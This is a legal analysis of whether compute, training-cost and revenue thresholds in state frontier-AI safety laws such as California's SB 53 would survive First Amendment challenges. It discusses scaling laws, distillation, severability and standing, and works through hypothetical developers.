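The summaries of risk assessments that SB 53 requires are the most open to legal challenge, because they would normally include forecasts as well as measurements. Suppose Alder reports that outside experts tested its model for four weeks and that the model answered 60% of their questions about handling dangerous viruses. Those results are measurements of Alder's own product, much like a figure for last year's emissions. If Alder adds that the model is unlikely to help anyone cause a mass-casualty attack, it is making a forecast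 that depends on what criminals, other companies and governments do.

The state could argue that these summaries differ from climate-risk reports because they concern a product the company is releasing, not the future of its business, and because the company has already made the assessment it must summarise. But these differences may not be enough, since the reports on risks to children also concerned companies' own products. The state would also have to argue that helping someone make a weapon is a more definite harm than showing a child harmful material, so a developer can test for it without taking a position on what people should read.

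Scientific disagreement also makes it harder for the state to get *Zauderer* review. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that shops must warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, although the danger was disputed. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about how much AI models help people who want to make weapons. But unlike those warnings, SB 53 lets the developer report that its model is safe.

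The state would also have difficulty defending the summaries as a way to correct misleading claims. California made this argument for its climate laws, but according to Morrison Foerster, the court found no evidence that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people. A state would need evidence that AI developers routinely mislead people.

### What could a threshold still change?

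A size threshold would probably help the state, on balance, when it defends a duty to publish information that a court treats as factual. Even under *Zauderer* review, a disclosure requirement can't be unduly burdensome, and the same requirement can burden a small company more than a large one. If writing and updating a framework costs $1 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $5 million. California's training-data law has no size threshold, so the state can't point to one when a small developer objects to the burden.

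The state risks a comparison like the one in *NIFLA* between a pregnancy centre and the business across the street. California can at least cite the cost of compliance as its reason for sparing Birch, but a judge may not find this convincing when Birch has just spent more than $100 million on a training run. Even so, *Sanchez* suggests that a state has some freedom under intermediate scrutiny to decide which companies should report.

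Under strict scrutiny, the compute threshold could help the state argue that its law is narrowly tailored, because it exempts developers whose models are too small to be dangerous (if compute does track danger). The revenue threshold would hurt the state's case, because California would be claiming a compelling need to know about catastrophic risk while not asking Birch about it.

But the risk summaries could fail strict scrutiny before a judge reached either threshold. The court in *Sanchez* looked for less restrictive ways to get the same result, and a challenger to SB 53 could suggest several. California could test models itself, set safety standards or encourage voluntary reports. It could also collect the assessments in confidence, as it already does for models used internally. The state would have to explain why the public, and not just its own officials, needs to read them. It would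 also struggle to produce evidence like the studies that supported the emissions reports, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, leaving little time to measure whether publication makes developers more careful.

The Ninth Circuit still counts speaker-based wording against a law. On October 29, 2026, it blocked a California law that barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Judge Tallman (2026) applied strict scrutiny after finding the law content-based, because it covered only those two topics, and speaker-based, because it applied only when the opinions were the employer's. A challenger to SB 53 could cite this case, but the speaker and the message were hard to separate there, because the same meeting would have been lawful if the employer had left out its opinions.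 SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework whatever its opinions are.

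## Do compute, cost and revenue lines track risk?

A state that requires safety documents from a few developers will have to explain why it chose them. The best explanation is that their models are more dangerous than others. The compute threshold partly supports this explanation, because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. But newer methods let developers build strong models with less training compute, so the connection is weaker than it was when 10^26 operations first became a legal threshold. Training cost is less closely related to danger than compute is, and revenue is hardly related to it at all.

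### Why more compute has meant more capability

A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how far off the predictions are. Loss falls steadily as developers use more compute. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and a simple version looks like this:

loss = a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and researchers fit a and b to past results. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much compute cuts loss by about 11%. The percentage cut is the same from 10^24 to 10^25 operations as from 10^25 to 10^26, so the formula gives no reason to set a legal threshold at 10^26 in particular.

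While AI progress depended on this kind of scaling, regulators could follow it from outside the companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that a company needed huge amounts of scarce chips and energy to build a better model, and that scaling laws roughly predicted how much those resources would improve it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued for using compute in regulation. They reasoned that models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and will rely on them more. Each of these links is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". As a hypothetical example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute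 with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds because the alternatives are harder to use. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer that uses less compute to escape the law will usually end up with a weaker model. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler therefore proposed using compute first, to pick out models for closer study, and then using capability tests to determine which precautions a developer had to take. They also thought a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties.

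This partly supports the state laws, since passing 10^26 operations mainly requires a developer to assess and disclose risks and does not stop it from releasing a model. But the states adopted the filter without the second step. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer above the European Union's threshold can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The state laws have no such procedure, and a challenger could propose it as a less burdensome alternative.

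### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, no model in public use had passed 10^26 operations, and no government had explained why it chose that number. Hooker also showed that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. She attributed this to better data and training methods.

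Hooker's examples are weaker evidence about compute than about model size, because a small model trained on a great deal of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little, under the formula used earlier to estimate training compute. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. A threshold that only triggers further inquiry can be wrong fairly often and still be useful.

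Hooker suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set share of each year's models, and an index that combines several measures. In its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds*, the AI company Cohere, where Hooker led a research group, also asked governments to consider thresholds that change over time.

### Strong models below the threshold

Evidence since 2024 has supported part of Hooker's argument. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did better than GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed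 about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern.

OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning at this stage can teach a model to reason through a problem before it answers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such methods let developers cut first-stage training compute about tenfold without losing performance. A competitor of Alder, the large frontier developer in the earlier example, might use them to match Alder's model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 10^24 in reinforcement learning. The state laws count both stages, but the total of 1.3 × 10^25 would be only 13% of the threshold.

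Outsiders can't be sure whether GPT-5 exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. One Epoch AI estimate put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would place GPT-5 below the threshold. But Epoch AI also used a figure of about $200 million for the first stage of GPT-4.5's training, which would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks training the mini models probably took less than 10^25 operations, under a tenth of the state threshold.

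Distillation can cost even less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had already trained, to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's own larger model. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) estimate in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000. Dogwood, the invented company that distilled its model, therefore has real counterparts, but none of this evidence shows that their models can help someone build a weapon.

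Developers can also improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power when someone uses it. OpenAI's o1 does better when it has longer to work on a question, and the state thresholds don't count any of that computing. Several small models can also work on a task together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of them are really less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

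*Beyond Training* (2026) cites research on four ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra compute when the model runs. It still treats training compute as a useful first check. One reason, given in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), is that a model with more training compute usually does better than one with less when both get the same amount of compute to answer a question. The newer methods have weakened the link between training compute and capability but have not removed it.

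### How long does the threshold separate dangerous models from others?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, show how quickly capability spreads. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered it competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked it third in the world at its best, although Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* attributes part of that shortage to American export controls on chips.

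Kimi K3 may or may not have passed 10^26 operations. If it trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would have passed in its first stage of training only if it used at least 830 billion parameters for each token:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^13) ≈ 8.3 × 10^11

That is about 31% of its parameters, and mixture-of-experts models often use a much smaller share. So the status of a model under the state laws can be unclear even if it is among the world's largest and best.

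Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In cybersecurity, one of the dangers the state laws name, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months. Open-weight models can also pass the compute threshold, so these delays don't measure how quickly capabilities reach models below it. A better guide is how long capabilities take to reach models that run on a personal computer, which Epoch AI estimates at less than a year. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold.

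A state could accept all this and still defend its threshold as an early warning. The developers with the largest training runs will usually encounter a new danger first, and a year's notice would help governments prepare for its spread. A challenger would answer that the law keeps requiring the same documents from large developers after that year, when companies below the threshold can offer the same capability without having to disclose anything about it.

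### Too many models above the threshold

The threshold could also cover too many models. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated to have passed 10^26 operations. The report projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but its scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 for that date and from 61 to 528 for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 81 by the end of 2028.

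Most of these models would no longer be near the frontier. In its middle scenario, Epoch AI expected only about 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Maldonado describes covering too many models as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators would spend too little time on the models that do pose such a risk.

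A frontier model can remain dangerous after better models exist. If it could help someone make a virus in 2026, it could still do so in 2030. That ability would matter less if society had developed better defences or if criminals had easier options. Heim and Koessler say that a threshold might need to rise as people learn which models are harmless, or fall as developers do more with less compute. A court would therefore need evidence about particular models before it concluded that the law covered too many models.

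*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids a fixed number by defining frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition would exclude most old models and include strong small ones like Dogwood's. But a developer would not know before training whether the law would cover it, because that would depend partly on its competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

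### Which operations count?

Compute thresholds are less precise than they look because experts disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the first stage of training. The state laws also count later stages, such as fine-tuning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would add the larger "teacher" model used for distillation and any work that the developer repeated or discarded.

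Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations on a version it abandons and 9 × 10^25 on the one it releases. The released model is below a 10^26 threshold if only its own training counts, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26 if the abandoned version counts too. *Practical Principles* warns that narrow counting rules would let developers hide much of their work from regulators.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases. A model may keep learning after its release, or it may invent a method that makes its successor cheap to train. States with identical thresholds could treat these cases differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Weil and colleagues are less concerned, because companies' compute totals often differ by a factor of ten or more and most companies will know whether they are covered. For companies close to the threshold, though, the ambiguity gives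 a challenger a separate argument that the law is vague.

### What a cost threshold would measure

None of the three states now has a cost threshold, but a later law could bring one back. California's vetoed bill and New York's 2025 text both set one at $100 million. California added the figure during debate on the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that critics feared a compute threshold alone would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper.

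In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming that an advanced chip rented for $1.80 an hour. They cited research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continued, the figures would change as follows:

| Approximate year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
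| 2026 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $18 million | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $9 million | 1.1 × 10^27 |

A fixed cost threshold exempts some less advanced models, but it also exempts models that were dangerous when they cost more. A copy of Alder's model would cost about $84 million to train in 2024 and $21 million in 2028, but it would be no safer in 2028.

Cost also depends on how well a company negotiates. The training run in the earlier example took 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer that paid $1.30 an hour would spend $91 million on the same run and fall below the threshold. A law could fix this by setting a standard price, but the threshold would then mostly measure compute again.

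It can also be unclear which costs count. Appenzeller and Perault describe a developer that spends $10 million refining a model that another company spent $40 million to train. The cost of the refined model could reasonably be counted as $10 million or $50 million. They also estimate that up to 90% of a model's cost goes to experiments and failed attempts before the final training run. At that rate, a final run costing $15 million could be part of a $150 million project. Counting the whole project would measure the developer's resources better but the model's danger less well, since failed experiments raise the total.

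A challenger could point to companies that a cost threshold wrongly excluded because they were efficient or wrongly included because they were wasteful. But a court would probably see the threshold as a crude way to find large projects, and would have little reason to suspect that legislators meant to favour certain opinions.

### The case for a revenue threshold

Appenzeller and Perault argue that a revenue threshold is the best way to spare start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, published their article. They argue that a company with substantial revenue can hire lawyers and auditors, while a start-up would have to take the money from product development. They say training cost doesn't separate the two, because a small company may have to spend $100 million or more to compete. They add that revenue is easier to measure.

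Their argument is about who can bear the burden of compliance. A legislature can sensibly consider that, but it doesn't show whose models are dangerous. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of who can bear the burden, because it excludes investment, and a company with $600 million in revenue may be losing money. Appenzeller and Perault acknowledge that even substantial revenue can mislead about what an AI company can afford. The thresholds in the proposals they discuss range from $5 million in Colorado to $100 billion in Texas, which suggests that legislators disagree about what counts as a large AI company.

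The number of users would be a better indicator of danger. If one user in 10 million wanted to build a weapon, a chatbot with 500 million users would have about 50 such people, and one with 5 million would probably have one or none. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to identify the most widely used models. They cite the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

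Revenue is a poor substitute for the number of users. Because the $500 million threshold includes affiliates' revenue, a retail group with a little-used model could exceed it. An open-weight model could reach millions of people and earn its developer almost nothing. States could have based the threshold on the number of users, and anyone challenging the laws in court would ask why they didn't.

The main objection is that revenue is a characteristic of the speaker, not the model. If a large contract pushed the annual revenue of Birch, the low-revenue developer with a model as capable as Alder's, above $500 million, Birch would have to publish a safety framework even though its model had not changed. Alder could stop publishing one if it lost its biggest customers.

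### Should the law look at the developer instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators should look at the developer, though not mainly at its revenue. They propose "entity-based" regulation for companies that spend heavily on developing advanced AI. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on such research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year.

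They argue that many dangers come from how a company works. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are harmless separately, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker model that knows about biological weapons. A law that regulates one model at a time could miss all of these dangers. The United States already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can spread.

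This argument helps a state explain why a safety framework should cover a whole company, including its security and its internal use of models. It also shows that a law can distinguish between developers for reasons unrelated to their opinions. It gives less support to a revenue threshold, because spending on AI research is part of the activity that creates the danger, while revenue may come from an unrelated business such as groceries. Ball and Ramakrishnan's text would cover a start-up with $80 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending, but the states' fullest duties would not apply to it.

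Weil and colleagues had taken the other side three months earlier, in comments to the expert group that advised Governor Newsom. They preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones for the time being, because the special problems these models pose come from the models themselves rather than their developers. They recommended adding capability tests and updating the thresholds often.

A spending threshold would also miss some risks, because a small team that distilled a dangerous model for a few million dollars would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They expect such a figure to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, but AI budgets are growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Since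 the proposal would cover only five to ten American companies, it would also face the same objection as the newspaper taxes.

### What could a court infer from a poor fit?

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds agree that there is no known change in risk at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan said that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to be catastrophic. Weil and colleagues compared thresholds to speed limits, since nobody can prove that 65 miles an hour is right and 66 is wrong. The comparison is limited because traffic engineers have crash records for roads with different limits, but states have no record of AI catastrophes at different levels of compute.

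The compute threshold's history still makes a hidden preference unlikely. As Maldonado notes, the Biden administration first used the number in a 2023 executive order, before any model on the market had passed it. Officials could not have known exactly which companies would exceed it, let alone what those companies would say about regulation. State legislators knew more when they copied the number in 2025 and 2026, but copying an existing number is an unlikely way to target particular companies.

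Gaps in the compute threshold also have an innocent explanation, because reasoning models and cheap distillation spread after the figure was set. That explanation weakens with time, since a legislature that left the threshold unchanged for years, despite reports that models below it are equally dangerous, would find it harder to claim that it is addressing the problem in steps.

The drafting history of SB 53 contains some evidence that legislators took a step-by-step approach to the revenue threshold. The July 2025 version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed required the attorney general to monitor catastrophic risk from developers with fewer resources. If the risk was substantial, the attorney general had to send the legislature a plan for managing it, but could not extend the law to those developers without new legislation. This suggests that legislators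 had postponed a decision about smaller companies rather than assuming they were safe.

The exemptions don't seem to reward friendly opinions. The revenue threshold spares start-ups, whose investors have campaigned against AI rules, and burdens Anthropic, which supported California's bill. A legislature that wanted to punish its critics would probably have done the opposite. California's legislature may have been responding to lobbying, but saving a company money is different from favouring its message.

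In the state laws, the revenue threshold also can't make the upper tier too broad, because it only excludes companies from that tier that have passed the compute threshold. This helps a state under intermediate scrutiny but not under strict scrutiny, since every excluded company has trained a model that the state classes as a frontier model.

### Which threshold is easiest to defend?

One way to compare the thresholds is to ask whether the danger would change if only the compute, cost or revenue changed. A court looking for a special characteristic would ask a similar question. By this test, compute tracks risk most closely, followed by cost and then revenue.

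| Threshold | Companies it may wrongly cover | Companies it may wrongly leave out | Connection with danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Developers of older or harmless large models | Developers that use distillation, better methods or more compute at the time of use | Moderate |
| Training cost | Developers that pay high prices or waste money | Developers that train the same model cheaply | Weak to moderate |
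| Revenue | None beyond those the compute threshold already covers | Developers with powerful models and low sales | Weak |

If a developer uses less compute and keeps its methods the same, it will usually get a less capable model. A compute threshold therefore measures one of the causes of the danger. To support this connection, a state can also cite the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which suggests that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk under existing law, even without a statutory threshold.

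A lower training cost may mean a different model or only cheaper chips. Cost is related to danger through the compute it buys, so a state would usually do better to measure compute directly. Company-wide spending on AI research is about as good an indicator of risk as training cost. It is less closely tied to any particular model, but it is separately related to risks such as theft and sabotage.

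A developer's revenue can change without affecting its model or safety practices. A state would do better to defend the revenue threshold as a limit on compliance costs than to claim that it identifies dangerous companies. If a court insisted on a special characteristic for the upper tier, the state would have to use compute as the evidence of danger and then justify exempting some companies that also meet the compute threshold. The exemption would be easier to justify if the law replaced revenue with a count of users or a measure of AI spending.

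## How would a challenge to a threshold be argued and decided?

Suppose Alder, the invented large frontier developer, sues California's attorney general in federal court to stop the state from enforcing SB 53's duties to publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments. Alder argues that the state is forcing it to speak while letting Birch, an equally capable rival with less revenue, stay silent. Under current precedent, Alder has a fair chance of defeating the duty to publish risk summaries but a poor chance of defeating the thresholds. Even if it persuaded the court that the revenue threshold was unconstitutional, the court might respond by making Birch publish too.

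### Do safety duties burden speech?

Alder must first show that SB 53 burdens its speech. This should be easy for the two duties it challenges, because a company that has to write and publish a document is speaking. California could reply that it is regulating a dangerous product and that the paperwork is incidental. But the federal courts that reviewed California's climate, content-moderation and training-data laws all treated the required reports as compelled speech.

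Duties that control how a company builds or releases a model are more contested. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) defended SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have required developers either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely dangerous abilities or to take precautions against their use. Critics said this requirement censored both a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and the output itself.

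Salib and his co-authors, all law professors, answer that model weights are hardly ever anyone's expression, because no human writes them and even experts struggle to read them. They say much the same about output, because developers design a chatbot to discuss almost anything, including subjects the developers know nothing about and opinions they reject. In their view, an AI model is a tool for expression, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than speech itself. They accept that a state could not forbid AI systems from criticising the government.

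Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues the opposite for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. He first cites the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that the reader's freedom matters, not the source of the text. He adds that a state could not get around this right by regulating only the developer, because the Court has held that burdening a bookseller also burdens the bookseller's readers. He also argues that a developer, much like a newspaper editor, makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

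Courts have not resolved this dispute. A Florida federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI on free speech grounds, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The case then settled. Barthold criticises the judge's decision and also rejects Justice Barrett's suggestion that protection may depend on a human making an expressive choice.

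The answer would have mattered a great deal for SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market. It matters less for SB 53, which lets a company release any model if it publishes the documents and follows its own framework. Salib and his co-authors were not writing about publication duties, so California can make little use of their argument in defending them. Barthold mainly targets limits on what chatbots may tell people, and Alder doesn't need Barthold's theory to show that a safety framework is speech.

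His theory could also help Alder if its framework promised not to release a model that gives useful advice on making viruses and the state sued it for breaking that promise. If output is protected, the lawsuit would keep speech from the public, though California would answer that Alder wrote the promise itself. The theory would also make it easier to compare AI developers to the press, and therefore to use the newspaper tax cases against a law that burdens only a few developers.

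But the public's right to information can also be an argument for disclosure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, the training-data case, that asks the Ninth Circuit to give governments substantial leeway for laws that give people accurate, useful information about products. A judge could accept Barthold's view of chatbots and still think people are better off knowing how developers test the chatbots they use.

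### Does the threshold hide a preference about content?

Alder would next argue that California chose the speakers to control the message. The state should win this step because all the usual kinds of evidence favour it. The definitions would cover the same companies if the duty concerned electricity use instead of catastrophic risk. The legislature's findings contain no complaint about anything large developers had said, and nothing in the known record resembles the attacks on "big tech" that accompanied Florida's social media law. New York would have more to explain because its law exempts university research.

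Courts seldom let a challenger like Alder search for hostile emails or question legislators under oath. They are also wary of attributing one person's motive to a whole legislature. In the training-data case, xAI argued that California was discriminating against its viewpoint, as Transformer reports, but the supporter's testimony it cited did not persuade Judge Bernal. A hostile sentence would help Alder much more if it appeared in SB 53's own findings.

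Alder's best argument at this step is therefore that a burden on so small a group is suspect in itself, whatever the motive behind it. Alder would cite *Minneapolis Star*, and California would reply that no court has applied that rule to software makers. Even if California won this argument, the law could still face strict scrutiny because of what the duty makes developers discuss.

### Does a special characteristic justify the line?

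If the small size of the group concerns the judge, California must identify a characteristic of large frontier developers, other than their opinions, that justifies treating them differently. For the compute threshold, it would argue that larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models. Some of its best evidence might come from Alder. Alder will struggle to argue that size is unrelated to danger if it has told customers or investors that its largest models need special precautions.

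Alder would compare Birch's test results with its own. California would then have to rely on Birch's smaller budget to justify the threshold, and the newspaper cases are divided on whether that is a valid reason.

The result may depend on whether the judge asks why California regulates frontier developers at all, to which the state has a good answer, or why it regulates Alder and not Birch, on which Alder has the better argument. *Turner* and *TikTok* do not settle which question is right, because neither case involved a law that exempted some members of the dangerous class for having little money.

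### How would the two duties fare under each test?

By this stage, the judge has to choose a test. The table gives each side's best argument under the three most likely ones.

| Test | California's best argument | Alder's best argument | Who is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Alder reports facts about its own practices in its own words | The size of the risk is a matter of dispute, and few companies have to discuss it | California on the framework's factual parts; Alder on forecasts |
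| Intermediate scrutiny | Preventing catastrophes is an important interest, and a state may begin with the largest developers | The law excuses an equally dangerous model, and nobody has shown that publication makes models safer | California on most of the framework; uncertain for the risk summaries |
| Strict scrutiny | The interest is compelling, and the law burdens very few companies | The state could test models itself or collect the documents in confidence | Alder |

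To avoid strict scrutiny, California will probably need to show that the documents are commercial speech. It can cite Judge Bernal's ruling, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), in which he noted that the Ninth Circuit had allowed compelled disclosures that did not propose a sale, as long as they gave information to people involved in "actual or potential" transactions. A business choosing between Alder's model and Birch's could use Alder's safety framework, but only to judge Alder, since Birch does not have to publish one.

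Under intermediate scrutiny, the state should easily prove that its interest is important. Salib and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has accepted interests as modest as preventing petty crime. The state would find it harder to prove that publishing a framework does enough to prevent a catastrophe. Alder would argue that publication by itself makes no model safer. California would answer that outsiders can find mistakes in a published framework, and that SB 53 also requires Alder to follow it.

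The thresholds are unlikely to decide the result under any of these tests, because Alder's objection to stating opinions in the risk summaries would be just as strong if Birch had to publish summaries too.

### Should Alder attack one duty or the whole law?

A company can ask a court to strike down a law entirely (a facial challenge) or only to stop the state from applying it to that company (an as-applied challenge). A facial challenge is risky because, under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the challenger must prove that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its "plainly legitimate sweep".

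In *Moody*, the trade groups focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. No one had closely examined the other services the laws seemed to cover, perhaps including direct messages. The US Supreme Court told the lower courts to work out everything the laws covered, decide which applications were unconstitutional and then weigh those against the rest. For the duty to explain why a platform had removed a post, the lower courts had to ask whether providing the explanations was too burdensome for each covered service.

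A facial challenge to all of SB 53 would probably fail this test. The law protects whistleblowers, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court could uphold those provisions and the basic transparency report even if it thought the risk summaries were unconstitutional.

Alder has two better options, one of which is a facial challenge to only the requirement to publish risk summaries. The court would still have to consider every company that must publish them, but there are only five to ten, and they all publish similar documents. That would be much simpler than sorting through the services of every large social media company.

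Alder could instead challenge the duty only as the state applies it to Alder. It could then show the judge an actual summary, mark the sentences that state an opinion and explain what it would prefer to leave out. This evidence would be specific, unlike xAI's in the training-data case. A victory would formally protect only Alder, but other developers would cite it immediately.

### Who can sue, and when?

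To sue in federal court, a company needs standing, which means showing that the law harms it or soon will, and that a court order would help. Alder can sue without first breaking the law and waiting for a fine. According to AI Law Wiki, Judge Bernal let xAI sue over the training-data law because enforcement could harm the company and the attorney general had not promised to refrain from it. Under *Ragland*, Alder may also object to its rivals' exemption.

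Other companies would find it harder:

- Birch could not challenge the framework duty, since it does not have to publish a framework. It does have to publish the basic report, but California cannot fine it for failing to, so a judge may doubt that it faces any real threat.
- Cedar, the rich software company below the compute threshold, has no duties. It could sue only if it had firm plans to train a larger model.
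- A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued. But it may need detailed evidence from them, and a member that prefers to stay out of the dispute may not want to supply it.

Timing also matters if a company wants a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, nearly three months after the governor signed the ban and five days before it took effect. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because of the delay, and xAI appealed.

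That ruling does not bind courts in California, but its reasoning would work against Alder. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a large developer that sued now would have to explain why it urgently needed relief from a duty it had performed for 11 months. A challenge to New York's law would also be late, because the final text dates from March 2026. Illinois's law is the best candidate for an early challenge, since its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028.

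A developer could instead wait for a state to sue it and then raise the First Amendment as a defence, but it would risk a fine if the defence failed.

### Could Alder win and still have to publish?

Suppose the judge decides that California may require safety frameworks but may not require them only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The judge could end the unequal treatment by releasing Alder from the requirement or by making Birch publish a framework too.

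The Supreme Court faced this choice in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). A 1991 federal law banned most automated calls to mobile phones. In 2015 Congress exempted calls made to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political organisations that wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption made the ban content-based.

Six justices agreed that the exemption violated the First Amendment, but seven voted to strike only the exemption and keep the ban. The political organisations that had challenged the ban still could not make their calls, and the debt collectors lost the right to make theirs.

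Justice Kavanaugh explained in the main opinion that when a law treats people unequally, courts usually prefer to remove the exemption and keep the general rule. The ban had worked without the exemption for more than 20 years, and Congress had said that the rest of the statute should survive if a court found part of it invalid. Justice Gorsuch, joined on this point by Justice Thomas, objected that the remedy gave the challengers no relief and harmed people who were not part of the case. He would have stopped the government from enforcing the ban against the challengers.

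*Barr* would be easy to apply to SB 53's text. If a court struck the revenue threshold from the definition of "large frontier developer," every frontier developer would meet the definition, and Birch would have to publish a framework.

It is less clear whether the legislature would have wanted that. The robocall exemption was a late and narrow addition to a broad ban, whereas the revenue threshold was part of SB 53 from the day it became law, and one of the legislature's stated aims was to spare smaller companies. Kavanaugh also said some cases of unequal treatment would be more complicated, for example where people had no fair notice of a new burden. In *Barr*, the Court protected debt collectors from liability for calls made while the exemption was in force. Birch would deserve the same protection for the period before the ruling.

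A court could not remove the compute threshold this way. Without it, SB 53 would cover every developer of a foundation model, including many with no connection to catastrophic risk. A court that rejected the threshold would almost certainly have to block the duties themselves.

Severability rules do not determine whether the invalid part of a law is the exemption for Birch or the duty on Alder. Under a severability clause, judges are to preserve the rest of a law when one part is invalid. SB 53 contains such a clause, and a general Illinois statute makes the provisions of each new act severable unless the act provides otherwise. New York courts ask whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the law to survive.

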